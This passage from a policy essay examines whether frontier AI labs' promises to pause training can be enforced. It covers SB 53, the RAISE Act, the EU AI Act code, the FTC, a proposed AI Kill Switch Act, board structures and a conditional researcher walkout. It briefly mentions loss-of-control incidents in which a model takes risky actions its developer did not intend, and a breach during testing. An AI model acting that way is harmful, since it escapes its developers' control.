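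A lab must keep such a promise for as long as its framework contains it. But the lab may rewrite the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. Tern's redrafted clause required 90 days' notice before any weakening, whereas California seems to accept an explanation afterwards. A court might decide that the old text binds the lab until the new one is published, but the lab could get around that by publishing sooner.

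*California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill. A six-month pause would cost Tern about $300 million in lost revenue, so even a fine it was certain to receive would barely affect its decision whether to pause, unless a court counted a great many separate violations.

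SB 53 does more to expose broken promises. Labs must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may not punish employees who report a violation to the attorney general, according to the official digest of *SB 53* (2025), though lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law in September because public documents lacked the risk tiers it was looking for, but if a lab quietly kept training past its trigger, probably only its staff would know.

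New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rule that labs must follow a published framework but may change it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Labs must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

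Neither state's law lets an official order a lab to pause. New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

Both laws may also be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

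### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the largest risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the act.

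The code comes closer to a pause commitment than either state law. Its signatories agree to implement a safety framework and set criteria for acceptable risk. They must then use those criteria to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Each company writes its own criteria, so a lenient company could still approve a dangerous model.

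A signatory may update its framework but must keep it "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A lab that weakened its rules while others kept theirs might fail to meet this requirement. If all the labs weakened their rules together, best practice would decline too, and the requirement would constrain them much less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the code's safety chapter far stricter than industry practice at the time.

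The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Tern's annual turnover is $2.4 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $72 million, less than a quarter of what the pause would cost.

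The Commission's power over sales could hurt more. It can require a company to restrict sales of a model in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. If a quarter of Tern's revenue came from the EU and depended on that model, six months off the market would cost it $300 million, as much as pausing. But a lab could keep training the model while it was off the market. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a risk, though it is less clear whether these could include a halt in training.

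The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as its preferred first step. If a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. No lab has imposed such a constraint on itself. A lab that offered to pause on these terms could no longer release itself from the promise, which would answer Hobbes's objection. But the company has to make the offer, and it would probably do so only to avoid something worse.

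### Deceptive promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A safety policy that a lab advertises but ignores could meet that definition.

The FTC has also pursued a company for changing a promise. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. It also objected to the company applying a weaker privacy policy to people who had given their details under the old one. A pause commitment is harder to enforce this way because Gateway's customers relied on its policy when they handed over their information, while few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to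 stop training under certain conditions.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can use subpoenas to obtain private records that would show whether a lab ever prepared for the pause it promised. But a company that meant its promise and later publicly withdrew it would have a good defence.

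### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting commerce and intelligence officials.

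A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day in fines. After 15 days, Tern's fines would exceed the cost of its six-month pause. Fines for other violations could reach $2 million a day.

But the trigger is a loss of control, which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. A lab that broke its promise to pause while its model behaved as intended would not meet that condition. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that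 prompted it.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. In late November it was still in committee.

| Law | Must a lab follow its own framework? | May it weaken the framework? | Maximum penalty | Can anyone order a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
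| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if it signed the code | Only if the framework stays "state-of-the-art" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model taken off the EU market |
| FTC's deception rules | Only if ignoring it would mislead customers | Yes, unless the change itself misleads them | Depends on the case | Not directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No | Not covered | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, after a loss of control |

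### Directors, trustees and shareholders

A lab's board can order a pause without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives directors legal protection if they order an expensive pause, but the public has no right to demand one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. A stock market listing would therefore let many more investors sue, though courts generally defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal stake in the decision.

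OpenAI has a further constraint because it began as a charity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control protects OpenAI's mission, because the company's founding documents put benefit to humanity ahead of any wish to build the technology itself. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept a nonprofit foundation in control and agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release. The agreement gives the attorney general some influence over the arrangement, but the committee still has to choose to use its power, and most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time.

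At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Its trustees own no shares, so they are better placed than executives to accept a loss of revenue. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is least independent when investors agree that it costs them too much money.

Listing on a stock exchange also subjects a lab to securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important. If a prospectus described a promise to pause that the lab's leaders had already privately abandoned, shareholders who lost money could sue. But if a lab quietly broke its promise and its share price rose, shareholders would have little basis to sue, because they would have to show a loss.

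The same law may make promises vaguer. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on such statements. So a lawyer preparing a lab's stock market listing would probably prefer "we aim to pause" to "we will pause".

### A conditional walkout

Under a proposal that circulated online in 2026, researchers at the leading American and Chinese labs would enforce a pause themselves. Each would promise to stop working for a set number of months on making models more capable, but the promise would take effect only once enough colleagues across the labs had made it too. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs, so that people could see how close the total was to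 the threshold.

The proposal leaves open how many signatures would be enough and how long the stoppage should last. Researchers would first say in a survey under what conditions they would take part. The author hoped for something like the voluntary moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists gave up work on organisms built from mirror-image molecules because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

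The obstacles are serious. The website would have to confirm that signers work at a lab without revealing them to their employer, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do this. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could face worse than dismissal.

A walkout also becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research. If agents write most of a lab's code, managers may be able to keep a training run going for months without the strikers. Labs slightly behind the leaders would also catch up if the threshold left them out. One reader of the proposal estimated that they were two to five months behind. If so, a year-long stoppage would need their staff to join too.

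A count of signatures could be useful even before it reached the threshold. If a lab's leaders learned that a third of their researchers would stop work over a broken promise, they would have to take that into account. The stoppage would cost the lab more than any fine under SB 53.

### What labs have asked of one another

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both became more open to slowing down together. In June, Anthropic said that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build systems for checking whether developers around the world had stopped or slowed. Nobody has finished building such systems. If they existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *The architecture of a pause*).

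On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. His essay did not announce an immediate slowdown (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

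On November 30, OpenAI proposed a series of common thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model had reached a threshold. But it named neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company had already asked frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. The newer proposal is more specific, but it still sets no requirement that a lab could break.

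On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement may help labs learn of one another's accidents, but it doesn't require anyone to pause.

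### Stopping only if others stop

If a pledge takes effect only when enough others join, a lab need not fear stopping alone. Suppose Tern and its two rivals each promise to halt for six months once all three have signed. If either rival refuses, Tern doesn't have to halt. If all three sign and stop, the share of the harm that would happen even without Tern falls, say from 80 percent to 20 percent, and developers outside the pledge cause that 20 percent. On the earlier figures, stopping is then worth 18 to Tern and it loses at most 10, so it has good reason to sign.

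That assumes the others really stop. If Tern could secretly continue while its rivals stood still, it would gain a six-month lead, and stopping might cost it 20 instead of 10. With no risk of exposure, it would face no penalty for breaking its word, so stopping would be worth only the harm it prevented:

0.8 × 20 = 16.

Since 16 is less than 20, Tern would cheat. Its rivals can do the same calculation, and if they expect cheating, they won't stop either.

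Verification helps in two ways. A lab that expects to be caught cheating has to weigh the penalty, which in this example must be at least 4 to deter it. Rivals can also resume work as soon as they detect the cheating, which shortens the lead the cheater can gain. Inspections can be imperfect as long as they find a violation before it produces a decisive advantage.

The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of power, which are hard to hide. But from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much the same as one serving customers, so inspectors would probably need records of what the chips were doing, or staff inside the company who could speak freely. OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors lets some outsiders observe one lab from the inside. A pause across several labs would need similar access at all of them, including Chinese ones, without revealing their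 technical secrets.

If a pause takes effect only when every serious developer joins, one refusal blocks it. A lower threshold is easier to meet but leaves more rivals free to catch up. The leading labs could begin with a pause of a few weeks and make a longer one conditional on others joining.

Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay products or limit output risk breaking it in both the United States and the EU. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. Common safety standards are easier to defend than an agreement among rivals to stop work. A government could reduce the legal risk by imposing the pause itself or by passing an exemption. The risk gives labs a real reason to want governments involved,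 but a lab that doesn't want to stop can also use it as an excuse.

### Whether legal duties shrink promises

The strongest objection to enforcing safety frameworks is that labs will respond by promising less. SB 53 punishes a lab for breaking a promise to pause but not for leaving one out, so a cautious legal department would cut the promise.

Some later events fit this prediction. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and Meta weakened its own in April. But OpenAI kept its rule on halting development and made its interim practice stricter in August, and according to an outside analysis, the April version of Google DeepMind's policy was an improvement overall.

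The labs also began weakening their promises before the law. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024 and narrowed its security standard in May 2025, and OpenAI published its own escape clause in April 2025. A possible $1 million fine doesn't explain well why Anthropic gave up a promise that could have required it to pause for years. Competition explains the pattern at least as well as legal risk does, although a company's lawyers may have given advice that outsiders never saw.

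There is better evidence that labs have separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its Preparedness Framework, which contains its rule on halting. A lab can put an ambitious promise in its voluntary document and argue that the law applies only to its compliance document.

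That argument might fail in court because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could describe either document. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a lab could abandon a promise it once meant without having made a false statement.

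If legal risk leads a lab to delete a commitment it never intended to keep, the shorter promise isn't necessarily a loss, because the lab's staff and the public learn something true. The loss is greater when the lab would otherwise have felt some pressure to honour the commitment.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum that every lab must meet. The EU code does this in part by requiring labs to set criteria for acceptable risk and make a decision based on them. Anthropic had signed the code when it dropped its promise to pause, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), licensed outside bodies would assess whether a lab's framework is adequate. A stricter law could require every framework to name a trigger and what stops when a model reaches it. Labs would then have a reason to set the trigger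 too high to matter, so someone outside the lab would also need the authority to reject it.
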